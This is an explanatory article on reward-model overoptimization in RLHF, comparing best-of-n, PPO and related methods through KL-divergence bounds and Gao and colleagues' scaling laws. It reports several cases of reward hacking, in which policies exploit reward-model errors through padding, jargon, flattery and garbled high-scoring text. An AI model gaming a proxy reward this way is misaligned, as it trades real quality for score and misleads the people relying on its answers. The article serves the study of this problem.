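# Do stronger reinforcement-learning algorithms push language models to more extreme reward-model optima?

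## What is being optimized, and what "stronger" can mean

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete answer to a question. Developers first train the model to continue human writing, then train it further to produce answers people rate highly. This later stage needs a score for each answer. People cannot rate millions of answers, so a second neural network, the reward model, supplies the scores. An optimization algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

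A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so optimizing against it too far can make answers worse. The algorithm's role in this is less clear. With the same reward model and computing budget, a stronger algorithm might push the language model further toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or it might simply reach a good result sooner.

### From human choices to a score

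Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an early version of the pipeline at OpenAI, for the task of summarizing posts from the forum site Reddit. They began with a language model that they had trained on human-written summaries. This starting model is the base policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the outputs; many papers say "reference policy"). Paid labelers then looked at two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. About 65,000 such choices made up the preference data, from which the team trained a reward model: a network that takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts the network until the difference between two scores predicts which summary a person would choose:

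P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a two-point difference corresponds to an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

The proxy reward is the score that the algorithm optimizes. It may come from a reward model or from another automatic checker, such as a list of criteria. The gold reward is the score that stands for true quality in an experiment. Human raters can supply it, but this is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels.

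Measuring both scores shows when they diverge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the proxy was a rubric for answers to medical questions, proxy and gold reward rose together for about 240 training steps. Gold reward then peaked at 31.2% and had fallen by step 600, while proxy reward kept rising, eventually reaching 72%. Overoptimization is this later stage, in which proxy reward rises while gold reward falls. The proxy-gold gap, which is how far gold reward falls short of what the proxy predicts, widened from 29 to 44 percentage points in the same run.

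Four methods of optimization recur in the research:

- Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small, limited steps so that answers which beat expectations become more probable.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.
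- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure of distance from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base policy gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the optimized policy gives it π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

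Suppose the base policy gives one answer 10% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time, while the other answers shrink proportionally from a combined 90% to 50%. The favored answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80 nats to the KL divergence from the base policy, and the others contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 nats, for a total of about 0.51 nats. Giving the favored answer every time would raise the divergence to ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The figure would be higher for an answer that started out rarer, such as 4.6 nats for one that started at 1%.

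Real training runs move much further from the base policy, because an answer consists of many words and the divergence accumulates over them. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies that ended 14 and 18 nats from their base policies. They limited the divergence by subtracting a multiple of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each proxy reward, so that departing from the base policy helped only if it raised the proxy reward by more than this penalty. The penalty kept the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained.

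### What an extreme optimum looks like

A reward model gives a score to any string, including strings unlike anything a labeler ever saw. An extreme optimum is an answer whose score is at or near the highest the model gives to any string. Some answers on the way to such an optimum look quite ordinary. For example, a plain answer about what regular exercise does for health is that it "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) pairs answers like this with a padded version that mentions "muscular fortification through resistance training" and a flattering one that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The paper uses many such pairs, covering length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, to compare automated judges, including reward models, with human raters. The automated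 judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

For flattery, however, the reward models favored the altered answer about as often as people did, so a gold reward taken from human raters would have the same fault.

An algorithm that optimizes such a score can turn a slight bias in it into consistent model behavior. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. As its proxy reward rose, its answers grew by an average of 86 words and filled with citations and legal phrasing. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

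The text stops being ordinary at larger distances. In the Reddit work, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately pushed one policy to about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of unrelated posts had the same misspelled "postponees", triple question marks and closing plea for help, although each still gave the rough gist of its post. At that distance, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

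In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for high-scoring strings directly, without a policy. Their program started with a row of x's and replaced one fragment of text after another to raise its score as an answer to "What is the best thing ever?" The result was a string in praise of authentic love that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The optimum also depends heavily on the reward model. When the team used ten reward models to rank several thousand people, things and concepts as the greatest ever, "Unconditional love" came first for five, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

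A direct search of this kind does not depend on how likely the base policy is to write the string. PPO and GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, and best-of-n can only choose among samples from the base policy. A bizarre optimum may therefore exist even if a given algorithm may never get near it.

### Efficiency, speed and reach

Studies vary optimization "strength", "pressure" or "power" in different ways, though writers often discuss it as one quantity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a schematic curve in which true preference eventually levels off or falls as "optimization strength" increases. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength by changing the KL penalty. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, increased it with larger models, more training steps, finer control over actions or better sensors.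 A claim about stronger algorithms has to be more specific, because "stronger" could mean at least three things.

**Efficiency per nat** is the proxy reward that an algorithm gains per unit of KL divergence. An algorithm is less efficient if it also changes wording, tone or topic in ways that don't raise the reward. An algorithm's reward-KL frontier is the highest reward it attains at each level of divergence. The tilted policy (the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward) sets a mathematical upper limit on that frontier.

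**Speed** is the proxy reward gained per unit of compute, per sampled answer or per training step. Developers care mostly about speed, since it determines how much training costs.

**Reach** is the highest proxy reward that the algorithm attains when someone runs it until the score stops rising.

An algorithm can lead on one of these and trail on another. The figures below are invented.

| Algorithm | Proxy reward at 10 nats (efficiency per nat) | Proxy reward after 100 GPU-hours (speed) | Highest proxy reward attained (reach) |
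|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

A developer who allows a fixed 10 nats of divergence gets the highest proxy reward from A. One who trains for a fixed number of GPU-hours gets the highest from B, and one who trains until the reward levels off gets the highest from C. If gold reward starts to fall once proxy reward passes 1.4, whichever algorithm is used, then A can barely enter the harmful region. B enters it soon after 100 GPU-hours, and C takes longer to reach it but ends up much further past 1.4. Which algorithm is most dangerous therefore depends on when training stops.

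The difference between speed and reach shows up in real training as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes. They fitted each recipe's results to a curve that relates the reward R to the compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the reward at the start, and A is the ceiling, which corresponds to reach. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has been achieved, so both describe speed. Changing how the processors divide the work of generating answers and updating the model raised B substantially but left A about the same. Replacing the loss function of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with either of two newer ones raised A by a large margin. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision,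 which few people would call a better algorithm, also raised A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that performed better on a small compute budget performed worse on a large one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes raising the ceiling and speeding up convergence as two aims that people frequently conflate.

The reward in those experiments was the share of mathematics problems solved, which a program can check against known answers. A higher ceiling therefore meant more correct solutions, whereas with a learned reward model it could mean more exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. The curves also plot reward against compute, so they don't show efficiency per nat.

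### The argument under test

The worry about better algorithms has a simple source. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, writes that too much optimization power makes the final model less useful, and that reinforcement learning, as a strong optimizer, is increasingly likely to exploit a reward function that offers it a smooth surface. If too much optimization does harm, a better optimizer would seem to do more of it. Written out, the argument has three premises:

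1. Better algorithms obtain higher proxy reward.
2. The highest-scoring outputs are those where the proxy is most wrong.
3. Developers do not stop earlier or repair the reward when the algorithm improves.

Therefore better algorithms by themselves cause more overoptimization.

"By themselves" means with the reward model, the base policy and the compute budget held fixed. In an older paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proxy reward rose and true reward fell as the models grew, and longer training eventually did harm too. These results come from larger models and longer runs, so they don't show the effect of a better algorithm.

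Whether a better algorithm obtains higher proxy reward depends on what "better" means. An algorithm with greater reach does so by definition, if it is run to its limit. A faster algorithm does so at a fixed compute budget, and a more efficient one at a fixed divergence.

The claim about the highest-scoring outputs concerns the reward model and the base policy, not the algorithm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A base policy produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and the third answer has enough of that feature to score highest. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative in ordinary samples. Average acceptability is 0.74 under the base policy. A policy that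 maximizes the reward without restraint always gives the third answer, which lowers average acceptability to 0.4, at a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the base policy.

A proxy can also be wrong without creating such a trap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of answers is perfect, so best-of-n under that proxy cannot systematically lower true quality, however large n becomes. The argument therefore depends on the proxy having errors in the outputs that optimization favors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, makes a strong version of this claim, asserting that amplified optimization systematically forces the policy into changes that the evaluator does not detect.

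The premise about developers is a claim about their behavior. A team that switches to a faster algorithm can train for fewer steps, or it can keep the old schedule and optimize further. It can also collect new human comparisons of the optimized policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Stiennon and colleagues trained their last reward models on preference data that included summaries from policies optimized against earlier reward models. The new comparisons take labelers' time, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also summarizes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated rounds slowed overoptimization, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

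## How much reward a given divergence can buy

The tilted policy achieves the highest reward possible at a given divergence, and a short derivation gives that maximum. Best-of-n, the simplest of the four methods, comes close to it under fairly broad conditions, so a more sophisticated algorithm has little room to gain more reward at the same divergence.

### The tilted policy

Take a single prompt and look for the policy π that maximizes the average proxy reward minus a charge for divergence:

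E_π[r] − λ KL(π, π₀)

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, and λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in the Reddit summarization work, pursues this objective. The solution is the tilted policy,

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ),

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that nothing beats it, write out the divergence of π from π_λ and rearrange. The objective becomes

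E_π[r] − λ KL(π, π₀) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π_λ).

The term λ ln Z is the same for every π. The divergence in the last term is never negative and is zero only when π is the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer. It also has the highest reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, since a policy with equal divergence and more reward would score higher on the objective. Lowering λ from a very large value towards zero traces out the whole reward-KL frontier.

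Suppose the earlier answer, which the base policy gives 10% of the time, has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. With λ = 0.455, the factor e^(1/λ) is 9, so the favored answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The other answers keep their combined weight of 0.9, so the favored answer now appears half the time. Average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with a divergence of 0.51 nats from the base policy.

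Policies close to the frontier must also resemble one another. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy stays within the same divergence limit as the tilted policy and earns an average reward lower by ε, it diverges from the tilted policy by at most ε/λ. Two algorithms that both come very near the frontier at 10 nats therefore give almost the same answers with almost the same probabilities, including the answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

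### The square-root ceiling

The size of the possible gain depends on how much scores vary among the base policy's answers. Suppose they follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(r/λ) slides it upwards by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged, so the gain in average reward is G = σ²/λ. Two bell curves of the same width whose centers lie G apart have a divergence of G²/(2σ²). Setting that equal to K nats gives

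G = σ √(2K).

The first nat buys 1.41 standard deviations of reward. Doubling that gain takes four nats, and 20 nats buy 6.3 standard deviations.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the same expression limits every policy, whatever method produced it, as long as the base policy's scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's. He notes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit. Only a change in the base policy or the reward model can raise it, for instance by giving the scores fatter tails. For one class of moderately fatter tails, the limit becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where the constant c depends on the tail.

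For other score distributions the square root may be only an upper limit. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a version for scores that lie between 0 and some maximum R, with a limit of R√(K/2). In the example with a single favored answer, that limit is 0.51, while the tilted policy gains 0.40. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain:

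G = λ [KL(π_λ, π₀) + KL(π₀, π_λ)]

In the example, this gives 0.455 × (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.40, as it should. The paper presents the result as a correction to the square-root rule, but when scores follow a bell curve, the two divergences in the brackets are equal and the formula reduces to that rule, σ√(2K).

### How far best-of-n moves

Computing the tilted policy exactly is infeasible for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, and its divergence has a simple formula.

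Give each answer a rank u, the share of the base policy's output that scores lower. An answer with u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the base policy writes. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the base probability of an answer by n uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times rarer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n, so

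KL = ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The reward model has dropped out. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats from the base policy whether the scores are excellent or meaningless.

The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, so the same answer almost never appears twice among the n draws. Many papers used the formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Even if best-of-n returned the better one every time, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

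The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely answer. The formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1, which is typical of long, open-ended answers. It is inaccurate for questions with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula gave a value well above the true divergence even at n of about 20. The errors are always overestimates, so a chart that uses the formula places best-of-n too far from the base policy and makes it look less efficient than it is.

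### Best-of-n against the ceiling

If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, the average score of the best of n draws is a standard statistical quantity, and we can compare it with the ceiling at the same divergence.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Ceiling, √(2K) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
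| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

A perfect algorithm could match the reward of best-of-16 at 1.56 nats of divergence instead of 1.84, and that of best-of-1,000 at 5.25 nats instead of 5.91. Greater efficiency could not reduce the divergence any further at these rewards.

Best-of-n falls slightly short because it uses only the order of the scores. The tilted policy also uses the distances between them, so it favors an answer more strongly if it is far ahead of the next. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when the two policies are exactly the same. The scores must have a hard maximum, and the share of answers below a given score must shrink exponentially as that score drops below the maximum.

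Several theorems extend the comparison beyond bell curves, but each relies on simplifying assumptions. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n with n = e^K and the tilted policy at K nats earn nearly the same reward when answers are very long. Their proof assumes that the language model generates each token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the ones before it, and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed these assumptions by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones and the reward depend on neighboring stretches of text. They showed only that the divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero as answers get longer, so some total divergence may remain. A sum of local scores is also a poor description of a learned reward model, which scores an answer as a whole.

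Other results replace the score with the win rate, which is the probability that an answer from the optimized policy outscores one from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). Each comparison involves n + 1 draws from the base policy, n for best-of-n and one for the base policy's own answer, so best-of-n holds the top draw with probability n/(n + 1). In their small worked examples, best-of-n's win rate was nearly the highest possible at each divergence.

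*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives that best possible curve, assuming continuous scores. The optimal policy is again tilted, but by the rank u instead of the score. Best-of-n's win rate stays within one percentage point of the curve at every n. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum about 67.6%. However, win rate is a poor measure of score differences at large n. Best-of-1,000 already wins 99.9% of comparisons, so even a policy whose answers scored much higher could win at most 0.1 percentage points more.

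### Closing the remaining gap

Soft best-of-n is one of two variants of best-of-n that come closer still to a tilted policy. It draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), so a higher score makes an answer more likely to be picked but doesn't guarantee it. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero, and the base policy as λ grows very large. If λ stays fixed while n increases, it approaches the tilted policy for that λ, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining distance at finite n.

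Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this multiplies the base probability of an answer with score x by (μx + 1)e^(μ(x−1)), which is close to the exponential factor of a tilted policy. In a numerical check, Best-of-Poisson needed at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same average reward.

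The figure of 0.007 nats assumes that scores are evenly spread, so it doesn't apply to raw scores from a reward model. The paper treats this assumption as nearly harmless because replacing each score with its rank makes any continuous set of scores evenly spread. But the replacement also changes the goal from a high average score to a high average rank, which is the same as a high win rate.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, avoided such assumptions by estimating the frontier for actual models. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from a base policy, scored them, and used the scores to compute the tilted policy's reward at each λ. They did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that had to respond safely to harmful prompts. In both cases, best-of-n lay on or near the estimated frontier for every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed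 well below it at every divergence tested, even though the team searched many training settings and reported the best run of each.

Reweighting 10,000 samples cannot measure a divergence above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so this evidence does not cover the 14 and 18 nats where the trained summarization policies of 2020 ended. The reward ceiling could also be different at larger divergences. In particular, best-of-n is no longer near-optimal when scores are heavy-tailed.

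According to the same paper, moving from the base policy to the frontier changes the average of any score, including gold reward, by that score's covariance with e^(r/λ)/Z among the base policy's answers. This change depends on the base policy, the two rewards and λ, but not on the algorithm. Once an algorithm has reached the frontier, the quality of its answers depends on the reward model's errors.

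Best-of-n can be near-optimal on the proxy and still be a poor way to use a flawed reward model. Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for average true reward and proposed a more complicated selection rule that penalizes answers the base policy rarely gives. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, later measured true quality as a win rate and the reward model's error as the share of answer pairs it orders wrongly. Under these measures, they found that best-of-n makes the best possible use of its samples when n is chosen well, but that too large an n still leads to overoptimization.

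### Speed and the price of a nat

Where these results apply, no algorithm can gain much more reward per nat of divergence than best-of-n. PPO and GRPO may have plenty of room to become more efficient, but only up to roughly the level of best-of-n. Any large advantage over best-of-n has to come from optimizing faster or moving the model further from its starting point.

A method can gain more reward per sample than another but less per nat of divergence. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing answers until one passes a fixed score. If one base answer in 16 passes, the method needs 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16. With bell-curve scores, it gains 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16, but it diverges from the base model by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Best-of-n would need about 42 draws to reach a divergence of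 2.77 nats, and would gain about 2.2 standard deviations.

The weakness of best-of-n is that it needs many samples for each answer it returns. For all but the smallest n, the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so reaching K nats takes about e^(K+1) samples, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. Five nats take about 400 samples and ten take about 60,000. Matching the divergence of the summarization policies that ended at 14 and 18 nats would take roughly 3 million and 180 million samples, and 20 nats would take 1.3 billion.

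With training, most of the computation happens before anyone uses the model. Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-8 using the best and worst of eight samples per prompt, after which a single draw was enough. Imitating only the best samples had produced little improvement. But a perfect copy of best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats from the base policy, and going further requires repeated rounds of selection or a method such as PPO or GRPO. These methods draw each new batch from a policy that earlier steps have already improved, so answers that were once extremely rare can become common enough to sample and reinforce. The Reddit policy that produced "postponees" was about 250 nats from its base policy. Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁰⁹ draws per summary to reach that divergence.

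## Best-of-n against PPO on the same reward model

PPO can move much further from the base policy than best-of-n can. Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same reward models, so differences in the results come from the method rather than the reward model.

### How PPO changes a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, the current policy starts each round by sampling answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program records the probability that the policy gave to every token it sampled.

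One score for a whole answer does not show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic or value function, to predict the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far. If the prediction is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token has improved the answer's prospects by 0.3. Write δ_t for this change at token t. The token's advantage adds up the changes from that point on, with weights that shrink by a factor w between 0 and 1:

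A_t = δ_t + w δ_{t+1} + w² δ_{t+2} + …

At the last token, the actual score replaces the critic's prediction. With w = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction before token t. A smaller w makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic's accuracy.

The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ_t be a token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its recorded probability. PPO maximizes the average of

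min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the recorded probability of a token is 20% and its advantage is positive. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 24%, so there is nothing to gain from raising it further. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops at 16%. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the objective still favors correcting the mistake.

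The clip lets PPO train on the same batch several times before sampling a new one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clip averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than the random policy on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation that takes little compute and stands in for a trust region, which is an explicit limit on how much one update may change the policy.

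The limit applies to each round, not the total, so a token that starts at 1% probability can reach 1.2% after one round and about 6% after ten.

Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing the clip with a KL penalty on divergence from the previous round's policy, and got somewhat worse results. RLHF often adds a different KL penalty, on divergence from the base policy, as the Reddit summarization work did. This penalty controls how far the policy ends up from its starting point, while the clip mainly controls how fast it moves.

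### The 2022 experiment

For the gold reward, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Their policies were GPT-3 models they had first trained on human-written demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

The team had the policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller models but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance.

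They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats) and, separately, PPO. PPO had no penalty for moving away from the base policy, except in one set of runs. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Gold rewards on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored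 the pothole answer above "A sponge", which few people would do.

### Two laws and their peaks

Average gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but along curves of different shapes. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ by method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it.

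Gold reward for best-of-n peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), a divergence of α²/(4β²) nats, where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance, α/(2β), as the highest gold reward.) Gold reward is back at zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For PPO the slope is α − β − β ln d. It is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where gold reward peaks at βd. Gold reward returns to zero when d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 (e²) times the divergence at the peak. PPO's curve therefore falls much more gently after its peak than best-of-n's, at least when plotted against divergence.

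This example uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for PPO.

| Divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 54.6 | −2.82 | 1.11 (peak) |

At 6.25 nats, best-of-n has peaked while PPO is still improving. At 25 nats, best-of-n has lost all its gains and PPO is close to its best. The last two best-of-n figures are theoretical, since reaching even 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per answer.

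Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. They did not test the PPO law this way, although they did check how well fits to the earlier part of a run predicted the later part. The PPO law is also likely to be wrong very close to the base policy, where its formula implies an infinitely steep rise.

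Better reward models made a large difference. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β. Because β appears in an exponent, a small reduction has a large effect. In the invented example, cutting β by 10% raises PPO's peak from 1.11 to 1.39 and moves it from 55 nats to 106, but raises the best-of-n peak only from 1.00 to 1.11.

The PPO law also gives a rough estimate of the gain from retraining the reward model partway through. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, final gold reward rises by β d ln k. At the invented peak, a second stage would add 0.77 and a third another 0.45. These figures assume that the distances add up, and the formula must break down for large k because the gain it predicts grows without limit.

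### Similar gold reward at the same proxy reward

PPO needed far more KL divergence from the base policy than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues attribute this to best-of-n staying close to the base policy while PPO's changes build on one another. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is consistent with the later results of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose best PPO runs stayed well below the reward-KL frontier.

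The difference mostly disappears when one plots gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence. Both methods then follow similar curves, in which gold reward rises with proxy reward, levels off and falls. Early on, PPO needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did.

If PPO were much better than best-of-n at finding the reward model's mistakes, its gold reward should have fallen well below that of best-of-n at the same proxy reward. The early gap is a mild effect of this kind, but PPO's higher peak is evidence against it. The damage seems to depend mainly on how far the proxy reward has risen, whichever method raised it. PPO can raise the proxy reward further than best-of-n can at any practical n, which makes worse outcomes possible, but a developer who stops PPO at its peak gold reward gets better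 answers than best-of-n can offer. These conclusions rest on comparing curves by eye, without a statistical test, and the team cut off the PPO curves at a proxy reward of 1.6 for readability.

The team also varied the size of the policy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the proxy-gold gap was also nearly the same, although a larger language model might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. After the same number of PPO steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point. These results differ from those in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. But the team tested only two policy sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

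### What the KL penalty improved

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added the base-policy penalty to PPO at several strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs.

A stronger penalty on divergence from the base policy raised proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably changing gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty also made the policy settle closer to the base policy, at a gold reward that an unpenalized run had reached earlier in training. The team compares this effect to early stopping. They left the penalty out of all their other PPO runs because it widened the proxy-gold gap.

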